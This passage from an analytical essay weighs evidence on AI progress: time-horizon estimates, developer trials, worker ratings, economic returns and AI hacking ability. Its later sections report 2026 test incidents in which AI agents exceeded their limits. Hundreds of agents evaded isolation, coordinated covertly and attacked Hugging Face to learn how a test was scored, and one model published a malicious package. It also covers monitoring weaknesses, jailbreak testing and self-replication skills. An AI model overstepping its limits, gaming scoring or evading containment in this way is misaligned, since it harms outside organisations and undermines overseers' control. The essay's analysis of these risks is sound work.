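Three days after OpenAI's report, Naam used its data, and similar data from Google, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He estimated the agents' time horizon inside each company, meaning the length of task they can complete 80 per cent of the time. He then compared it with the horizon that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict for METR's tasks. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

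The predicted horizon for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about twelve and nine minutes. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

OpenAI's two published bands are enough for a rough check. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two bands, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates:

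| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's twelve. But the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Three of the four horizons lie below two hours, where the curve is an extrapolation, so none of them is exact. Over those seven months, agents became much more useful to people who check the work and can redo it when the agent fails, but only slightly more useful to people who want to leave an agent alone with the job.

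One of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. It was never meant to produce horizons, and METR itself distrusts its estimates above 16 hours. But the comparison can be made without the index. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon about 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. If the same ratio holds for Astra, a 50 per cent horizon of a working week implies an 80 per cent horizon of about seven hours, still some 36 times Naam's twelve minutes.

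Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work after a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. The growth is impressive, but Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the measure is too different from OpenAI's to compare. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at METR's pace. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models were roughly level in November, so a 20-month lead is very unlikely.

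The objection about impossible tasks is the best of the three. The makers of a benchmark try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but nobody screens what a researcher types on a busy day. Some requests rest on a mistake or need a password the agent doesn't have. If a tenth of all requests are like this, even a perfect agent scores 90 per cent, and if a fifth are, it can only just reach 80. Applying the same rough method to the tasks that remain gives these horizons:

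| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months |
| 40% | 34 min | 2 h 25 min | 3.4 months |

If one request in five were impossible, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about twelvefold. If two in five were, the October horizon would be about nine times as long and the gap would be less than fourfold. The 80 per cent horizon barely changed over time if every request was possible, but doubled every six months if a fifth were impossible. Naam is right that agents are much less reliable at work than on tests, unless impossible requests are very common. Whether they are also improving much more slowly, as he claims, depends on the share of requests that are impossible, which nobody outside the companies knows.

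Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project. On a handful of tasks from its own code, it once found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI could count as a ten-hour task or more at METR. The two companies' agents would then look less weak, but they would be no more useful to the researchers who have to fix the failures.

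### Tasks that need judgement

Two days after OpenAI's report, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published the update that extended the time-horizon chart. The update also included kinds of tasks that the chart leaves out. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs much as they might judge a colleague's proposal. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

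METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But METR rated the evaluations designed by the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", though that bar was evidently lower than being useful to METR. A year earlier, the best models had been "clearly below the bar".

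These results are weaker evidence than a time horizon. A few expert opinions can't provide a precise growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Philosophical arguments also have no agreed correct answers, so a test can only compare a model's ratings with those of human judges, who may disagree. Still, the tasks bear closely on worries about automated research, because an AI that can carry out any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth doing will depend on people to choose.

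Other tests showed the same weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. The papers' writers worked with the researchers and supplied their main research questions, which agents then had to answer with thousands of dollars to spend on AI models. The answers could not have been in the agents' training data, and nobody told the agents which hypotheses to try or when to abandon one. The agents were not up to the task. Two papers are a small sample, but the design is good because it tests the part of research that comes before there is anything to grade.

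The Decoder describes case studies in which agents modernised scientific software. Their rewrite of a genetics program cut the time to process one stretch of DNA from 1,610 seconds to 27 and made fewer errors. But across the studies, agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence. Such speedups are therefore of little use to scientists who can't check the results.

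The pattern fits how developers train reasoning models, since reinforcement learning needs results that a program can score. Epoch AI found evidence that progress has sped up, but mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, and it warns that work that is harder to check may not have had the same boost.

Models have also improved at some work outside benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it applies to people. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The two attempts used different tasks, so the improvement is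 hard to quantify. A project plan that meets two thirds of the requirements may also still be useless if the missing ones are essential.

### Developers with and without AI

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Even then, METR warned that nobody knew how the rapid gains on tests corresponded to real-world impact, since the models of the time could not reliably do the job of a remote assistant.

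That spring METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks that their projects needed. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed that it had saved them 20 per cent.

The trial is one of the best pieces of evidence on the sceptical side, because it compared the same people doing real work with and without AI and showed that they misjudged their own speed. That misjudgement is a reason to discount every survey in which employees estimate how much faster AI makes them, including surveys from the AI companies. The slowdown itself is a narrower finding, because the developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they were using models from early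 2025.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), a follow-up that summer, pointed to one cause. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on similar tasks and passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of them. METR then reviewed some of its work by hand and found nothing that a maintainer could have accepted as it stood. Maintainers also want things like documentation and readable code, which the tests don't measure. A benchmark based on those tests would have scored the agent at 38 per cent, even though people would have had to finish every reviewed task themselves.

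METR repeated the trial with the tools of late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took about 4 per cent less, also with a range that included no effect. METR did not trust these numbers much, because many developers would not take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore probably missed the cases in which AI helped most.

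METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everybody an AI model. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

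The pilot found a difference between two models released in the same year when people used them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer models only do better on benchmarks. But a computer can measure running time, so the task is still the kind of research whose results are easy to verify. The pilot also doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI.

### What workers think of AI's output

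Programmers and AI researchers are a small part of the workforce. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI's work from people in almost every kind of job. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of each occupation's tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, which excluded purely physical work. For each task, they wrote one or two concrete examples and had 5 of 41 models respond. People with experience of the job then rated each response from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A 7 means the work is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

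Across all 41 models, 60 per cent of responses scored at least 7, 50 per cent at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. Legal work had the lowest share of usable responses, at 50 per cent, and the written side of installation and repair had the highest, at 69 per cent.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 to 70 per cent. Mertens and colleagues report that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which sounds slow. But they also report that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend.

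Both figures describe the same improvement. In these data, length makes very little difference. A task that takes ten times as long lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by only 0.27, or from about 60 per cent to 53. The rise from 60 to 70 per cent took 15 months and raised the log-odds by

ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.44,

or about 0.35 a year. Dividing 0.35 by 0.27 gives 1.3 tenfold increases in length a year, which is one doubling every 2.8 months. The horizon races ahead because the curve is nearly flat.

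When success rates fall this slowly as tasks get longer, a time horizon means almost nothing, and success rates at a fixed length are a safer guide. Extending the line for late 2025 gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 2,000 hours, a full working year, and an 80 per cent horizon of under a minute. Neither is credible. They also show how Naam's choice of 80 per cent can produce enormous ratios whenever success depends more on the kind of task than on its length.

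The study probably overstates how well AI would do in a real job, because each task came as a self-contained text. An employee has to find out what the client wants and which of three spreadsheets is current. The reviewers also rated the responses without having to live with the consequences. But the data end in 2025, before the large gains that OpenAI and METR reported for coding agents. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

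### A low level and a slow rise

An AI system can be bad at a job and improving quickly, or fairly good at it and hardly improving. Much of the argument about real-world performance runs these two things together. The yearly gain in log-odds separates them, because it measures how fast the success rate is rising wherever it started:

| Measure | Period | Gain in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text tasks of 1.5 hours, rated by workers | 2024–2025 | 0.35 |
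| SWE-bench Verified | 2024–2025 | 1.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 1.30 |
| Competition mathematics | 2024–2025 | 2.60 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 2–4 hours | March–October 2026 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 4–8 hours | March–October 2026 | 2.2 |

The figures for the three benchmarks come from Gundlach and colleagues, before they held cost fixed. Over roughly the same period, models improved on ordinary office work about a third as fast as on SWE-bench and a seventh as fast as in competition mathematics. This is good evidence for the milder version of the stagnation view, that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress. Some of the difference may come from reviewers who reject almost any work, which keeps the success rate down however good the model is.

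Success rates at OpenAI are lower but have grown faster. Agents there complete fewer than half of the longer tasks, but their success rates rose about as quickly as benchmark scores do. Changes in delegation may explain some of that rise, but they would have to explain nearly all of it to support the claim that agents are stuck.

The length of task that AI can complete differs greatly between fields. METR (2026) reports that these time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because models see poorly, and that one model could do only about two minutes' worth of coffee-making. If both horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is 64 times shorter is six doublings, or two years, behind. The gap would be a sign of stagnation, rather than a delay, only if it kept growing, and few fields outside software have been measured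 for long enough to tell.

METR's note also gives a reason why benchmarks may exaggerate growth. Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years, so its tests are concentrated where progress is likely soon. Work that AI will still be unable to do in five years rarely gets a benchmark, because every score would be zero.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay published on the blog Second Thoughts in the days of GPT-4, made a related argument. It pointed out that self-driving cars were late despite astounding progress, because engineers could discover the next set of problems only by solving the current one. For example, nobody had planned for pedestrians who would disable a car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The essay predicted that human-level AI would take decades for the same reason. It also noted that the tests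 AI was then passing needed no background knowledge of a workplace and no long, iterative thought. Models have since learned to work through long problems, as their proofs show, but the need for background knowledge is still much of what separates OpenAI's delegated tasks from a benchmark. The argument is a good reason to expect surprises on the way to full automation, but it gives little basis for estimating how long each one will delay progress.

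### Returns to companies and economies

OpenAI's researchers clearly value their agents. EconoTimes reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. In a survey of 101 people, the median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Respondents also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement.

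Research has not increased as much as the use of agents. Grendel1209 (2026), commenting on the forum LessWrong in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as much AI as in July and changing about eight times as much code, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. It could also mean that researchers choose better experiments, or that the supply of chips now limits how many they can run. OpenAI had warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck.

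Outside the AI companies, the returns have been harder to find. In February 2026, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI. More than 80 per cent said it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The AI100 panel likewise remarked in November that AI does not yet cover its costs.

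These results do not require weak models. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on the whole economy with a simple product:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

He expected firms to find AI worthwhile for about 4.6 per cent of all tasks within ten years and to save about 14 per cent of the cost of each. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of only about 0.7 per cent over the decade. Both inputs came from early studies of much weaker models. If AI saved half the cost of a fifth of all tasks, the gain would be 10 per cent. But the formula still shows how a tool can save its users a lot of time and barely appear in national statistics if it is worth using for only a few tasks.

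Hong and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the benchmarks. Developers calibrate them against older models, choose tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes train for the test. Even when a model is good enough, a firm still has to reorganise its work around it. The firm gains little if a clerk drafts a report in ten minutes but the report still waits a week for a manager's signature.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan base their position on this kind of delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so they do not hold the stagnation view. But they see a "growing chasm" between what models can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, and less on what the newest model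 can do.

Their account explains better than either "AI is stuck" or "AI is about to replace everyone" why AI's proofs and coding records can coexist with the executives' answers. If institutions determine the pace, governments can influence the outcome by reforming them. Kapoor and colleagues consider society's ability to withstand AI's harms the most neglected defence.

The account is less convincing for the AI companies, which have changed very fast. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour, and in October they averaged 5.7 workdays a day for each researcher. A hospital or a tax office may well need ten years for such a change, and its caution will delay both the benefits and the harms of widespread use. That caution does not slow a company that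 uses AI to build the next model, or a criminal who can try a new tool without anyone's approval.

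## Hacking and code-breaking: whether more capable models are more dangerous

The third step of the argument from progress is that much more capable systems would bring serious dangers. Computer security is a good field for testing this claim because testers can measure how well a model breaks into a practice network, and real companies can report break-ins.

### Security tests from 2023 to 2026

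The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and grades its security tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By 2025 the best models completed 50 per cent. That year AISI also tested the first model that could do any expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience.

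Models still struggled with long attacks. AISI builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete many steps in sequence. On one range with nine stages, 2025 models often completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two.

Within months, newer models were completing ranges. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed a second range, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

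AISI measures time horizons for security tasks much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. The exact pace is uncertain, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks are now too easy to measure its limit.

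The practice networks are easier than most real targets because they are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with some access to the network. AISI says its results do not show how well the same models would do against defended systems.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic reported a result against HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method computers use to prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

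Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly helped with project management. One AI agent had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

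Cryptographers state the strength of a scheme as the number of steps an attacker needs, written as a power of two. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the best known attack had needed about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new one needs about 2³⁸, which is less by a factor of

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million.

The Hacker News (2026) gives the new attack's expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each step takes equally long in both attacks, the old one would take about 28,000 years on the same machine.

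Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as safe as people had thought, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

No product had to change, because HAWK was experimental, according to Leiden University. Human cryptographers also break candidates late in such competitions. Another scheme, SIKE, for example, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK therefore showed that AI was as good as skilled human specialists, not better than them. But Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. An attack that runs from start to finish is also unusually solid evidence, because anyone with a suitable server can check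 it.

### From 829 to 896 bits

RSA is an older, widely used encryption method. Its public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can break the key. The usual measure of a key's strength is the length of this number in bits, or binary digits. Researchers test that strength by trying to factor published challenge numbers.

The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020, according to PrimePages. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with the help of Claude, PostQuantum.com reports.

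Each extra bit doubles the size of the number but adds far less than that to the work of factoring it. For the best method known for numbers this large, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. Leaving out smaller corrections, the formula gives these comparisons:

| Length in bits | Decimal digits | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
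| 829 (record from 2020) | 250 | 1 |
| 862 (3 September 2026) | 260 | 2.6 times |
| 896 (19 September 2026) | 270 | 6.7 times |
| 1,024 (older keys) | 309 | 200 times |
| 2,048 (common today) | 617 | 230 billion times |

The new record was therefore about seven times as hard to achieve as the old one. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the security of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it is about as hard as trying every possible 74-bit secret key. Keys of 1,024 bits are about 30 times as hard to break as the new record, and Weis considers them vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips. This method is still far from being able to break 2,048-bit keys.

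The RSA record is weaker evidence of AI's ability than the attack on HAWK. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines, but they did not find a better way to factor numbers. The old record may have lasted six years partly because few people wanted to use the computing power needed to break it. However, the agents reduced the skilled labour that such a project takes, and a shortage of skilled labour also limits many attackers.

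### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, models that companies were testing for hacking skill broke into real systems. In the largest case, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard security test. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

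Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

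Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases the company found in its own records, all from tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

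Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, 43 runs in which AISI tested Mythos 5. In nine of them (21 per cent), the model went outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

Meta and Google had similar trouble. Meta confirmed a break-in during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

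One objection is that these incidents were accidents of testing. This has some merit in the four Anthropic cases, where a test was connected to the internet by mistake and the models had been told that nothing was real. The companies had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that they build into released models, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic at first relied heavily on this explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", though it later backed away from that letter.

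The objection fits the other two cases less well. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, which was its normal practice at the time, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. A configuration mistake also explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it carried on when the evidence suggested that the system was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

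It is harder to say how much of this came from rising ability. Companies ran far more agents in 2026 than before, so they would have had more accidents even if the models had stayed the same. Anthropic's last search, of about 481 million records, found the same four incidents and no others as bad. That makes such behaviour look extremely rare, but most of those records did not come from security tests with a live connection. AISI's 21 per cent is a better guide to how Mythos 5 behaves when it has both the opportunity and a task that calls for hacking.

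A fair comparison would put older and newer models through the same sealed test and count both attempted and successful escapes. If older models tried as often but failed, greater skill alone would have made a harmless fault harmful. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects much worse incidents if progress continues and the industry does not make safety a higher priority. He also thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

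### Attacks by people using AI

OpenAI and Anthropic did not want those break-ins, but criminals use AI agents to attack systems deliberately. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the NCSC had seen.

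Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage without being new. An attacker who cares only about money will go ahead when

chance of success × value of the loot > cost of the attack.

In an invented example, a small firm has a 5 per cent chance of falling to an attack that would earn the attacker $20,000, so the expected gain is $1,000. If the attack takes $3,000 worth of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can do the job for $100, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm's defences haven't changed. But if the firm improves its defences until the chance of success is 0.1 per cent, the expected gain falls to $20 and the attack would lose money. The NCSC can therefore be right both about the rise in attacks and about better defences as the remedy.

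The remedy only helps organisations that apply it, and many never have. The finding also covers only one autumn's attacks, carried out partly with open models that are weaker than the best closed ones. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. At the pace it measured for security tasks, that lag is one or two doublings of the time horizon. So these attacks are a poor guide to those of the following autumn, when criminals will probably have open models about as good as the closed models of 2026.

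### Safe because it cannot

A company can argue that its model is safe for several different reasons. One way to separate them is to write the risk as a product:

risk = P(able to do serious harm) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds despite safeguards, if it tries).

The inability argument relies on the first factor. If a model cannot do serious harm, its aims and the quality of its safeguards hardly matter. The argument is attractive because ability is easier to test than aims, and it was nearly sufficient for the chatbots of 2022.

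In 2026, Anthropic's case that its models were safe still relied heavily on their limited abilities. In October 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its models of July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report lists two weaknesses of that claim. The models may have more of this ability than Anthropic believes, and the ability may change suddenly with scale.

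In October, METR published a review of that part of the report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to align the models with people's wishes. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

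The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Its conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it depends on the factor that AI progress changes most directly.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the danger could grow. Suppose a harmful operation would take skilled people 1,000 hours. A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 40 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people that long. This horizon doubles every four months, and the model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model attempts the operation, and safeguards stop half of all attempts.

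| Months from now | Chance that the model is able | Overall risk | Attempts that safeguards must stop to keep the risk at its first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 12 | 24% | 1.2% | 92% |
| 24 | 72% | 3.6% | 97% |

The risk grows almost twentyfold in two years, even though the model's aims and the safeguards stay the same. Nobody has measured horizons near 1,000 hours, so the dates are unreliable. If capabilities really plateaued, the model would stay in the first row. Otherwise, the risk stays low only if safeguards improve or models become less inclined to do harm.

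### Tests that are too easy

The inability argument also depends on tests that a model fails, and these are running out. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects of several weeks fully and reliably. It based that judgement partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, and partly on the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task. Those grounds are reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than a test the model clearly fails.

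Testers can wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability if they stop after its first answers. In Anthropic's second code-breaking project, the target was a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first would not engage with the problem and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to give up because they think such problems are impossible, and kept asking for new ideas. Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the best one known. The attack does not affect the full cipher, and even the weakened version remains far beyond any practical attack.

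### Whether safeguards keep up

Safeguards have improved in places. AISI's testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help with requests it is supposed to refuse. They needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The time required rose about fortyfold, much faster than most measures of ability have grown. But the testers still got past the safeguards, as they have with every system they have tried.

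More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on GPQA with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it. Safeguards are also much weaker outside biology, and people who download an open model can remove most of them cheaply.

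These figures concern people who misuse a model, and they provide little evidence about models that act against their developer's wishes without anyone asking, as the agents at OpenAI did. The usual safeguards against such behavior are isolation and monitoring, and both fell short in 2026. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI and Anthropic have since changed their practices, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests. It is too early to know whether these changes are enough.

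### Defenders have the same models

More capable models also help the people who protect systems. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July, before anyone relied on the scheme. Without AI, people might have found the flaw only after HAWK was in use around the world. AISI also says that defenders report significant advances in finding weak points with recent models.

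Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. Withdrawing HAWK took a day because nobody used it. Repairing a hospital's old software can take months, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Anthropic says that models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and fix them all. Its researchers had the same problem with the weakened AES. Claude found the improved attack in a week, and two people then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. If AI also learns to write and test repairs reliably, the balance could shift towards defenders, since a software company can fix a flaw once for all its customers.

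### From hacking to loss of control

Many people who worry about advanced AI fear hacking less than loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer stop them. Skill at hacking is an imperfect guide to that danger. A program can check whether a break-in worked, so models can practise hacking as they practise mathematics. Keeping control away from people for years would take judgement in situations nobody has rehearsed, and current models are much worse at that.

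AISI tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. On simplified versions of the tasks involved, success rates rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted, and considered success in real conditions unlikely. These findings predate Mythos Preview.

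The incidents of 2026 also happened in tests that required hacking. An agent that goes too far in a hacking task may behave well in other work, such as answering letters. The agents were trying to get a better test result, and nothing in the investigators' conclusions suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power.

That last point is less comforting than it sounds, because Hinton's argument about control only requires an AI to find power useful for some other goal, not to want it for its own sake. The agents at OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when hundreds of them evaded their isolation, organised themselves and attacked another company in pursuit of a score. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents had left tens of thousands of readable messages.
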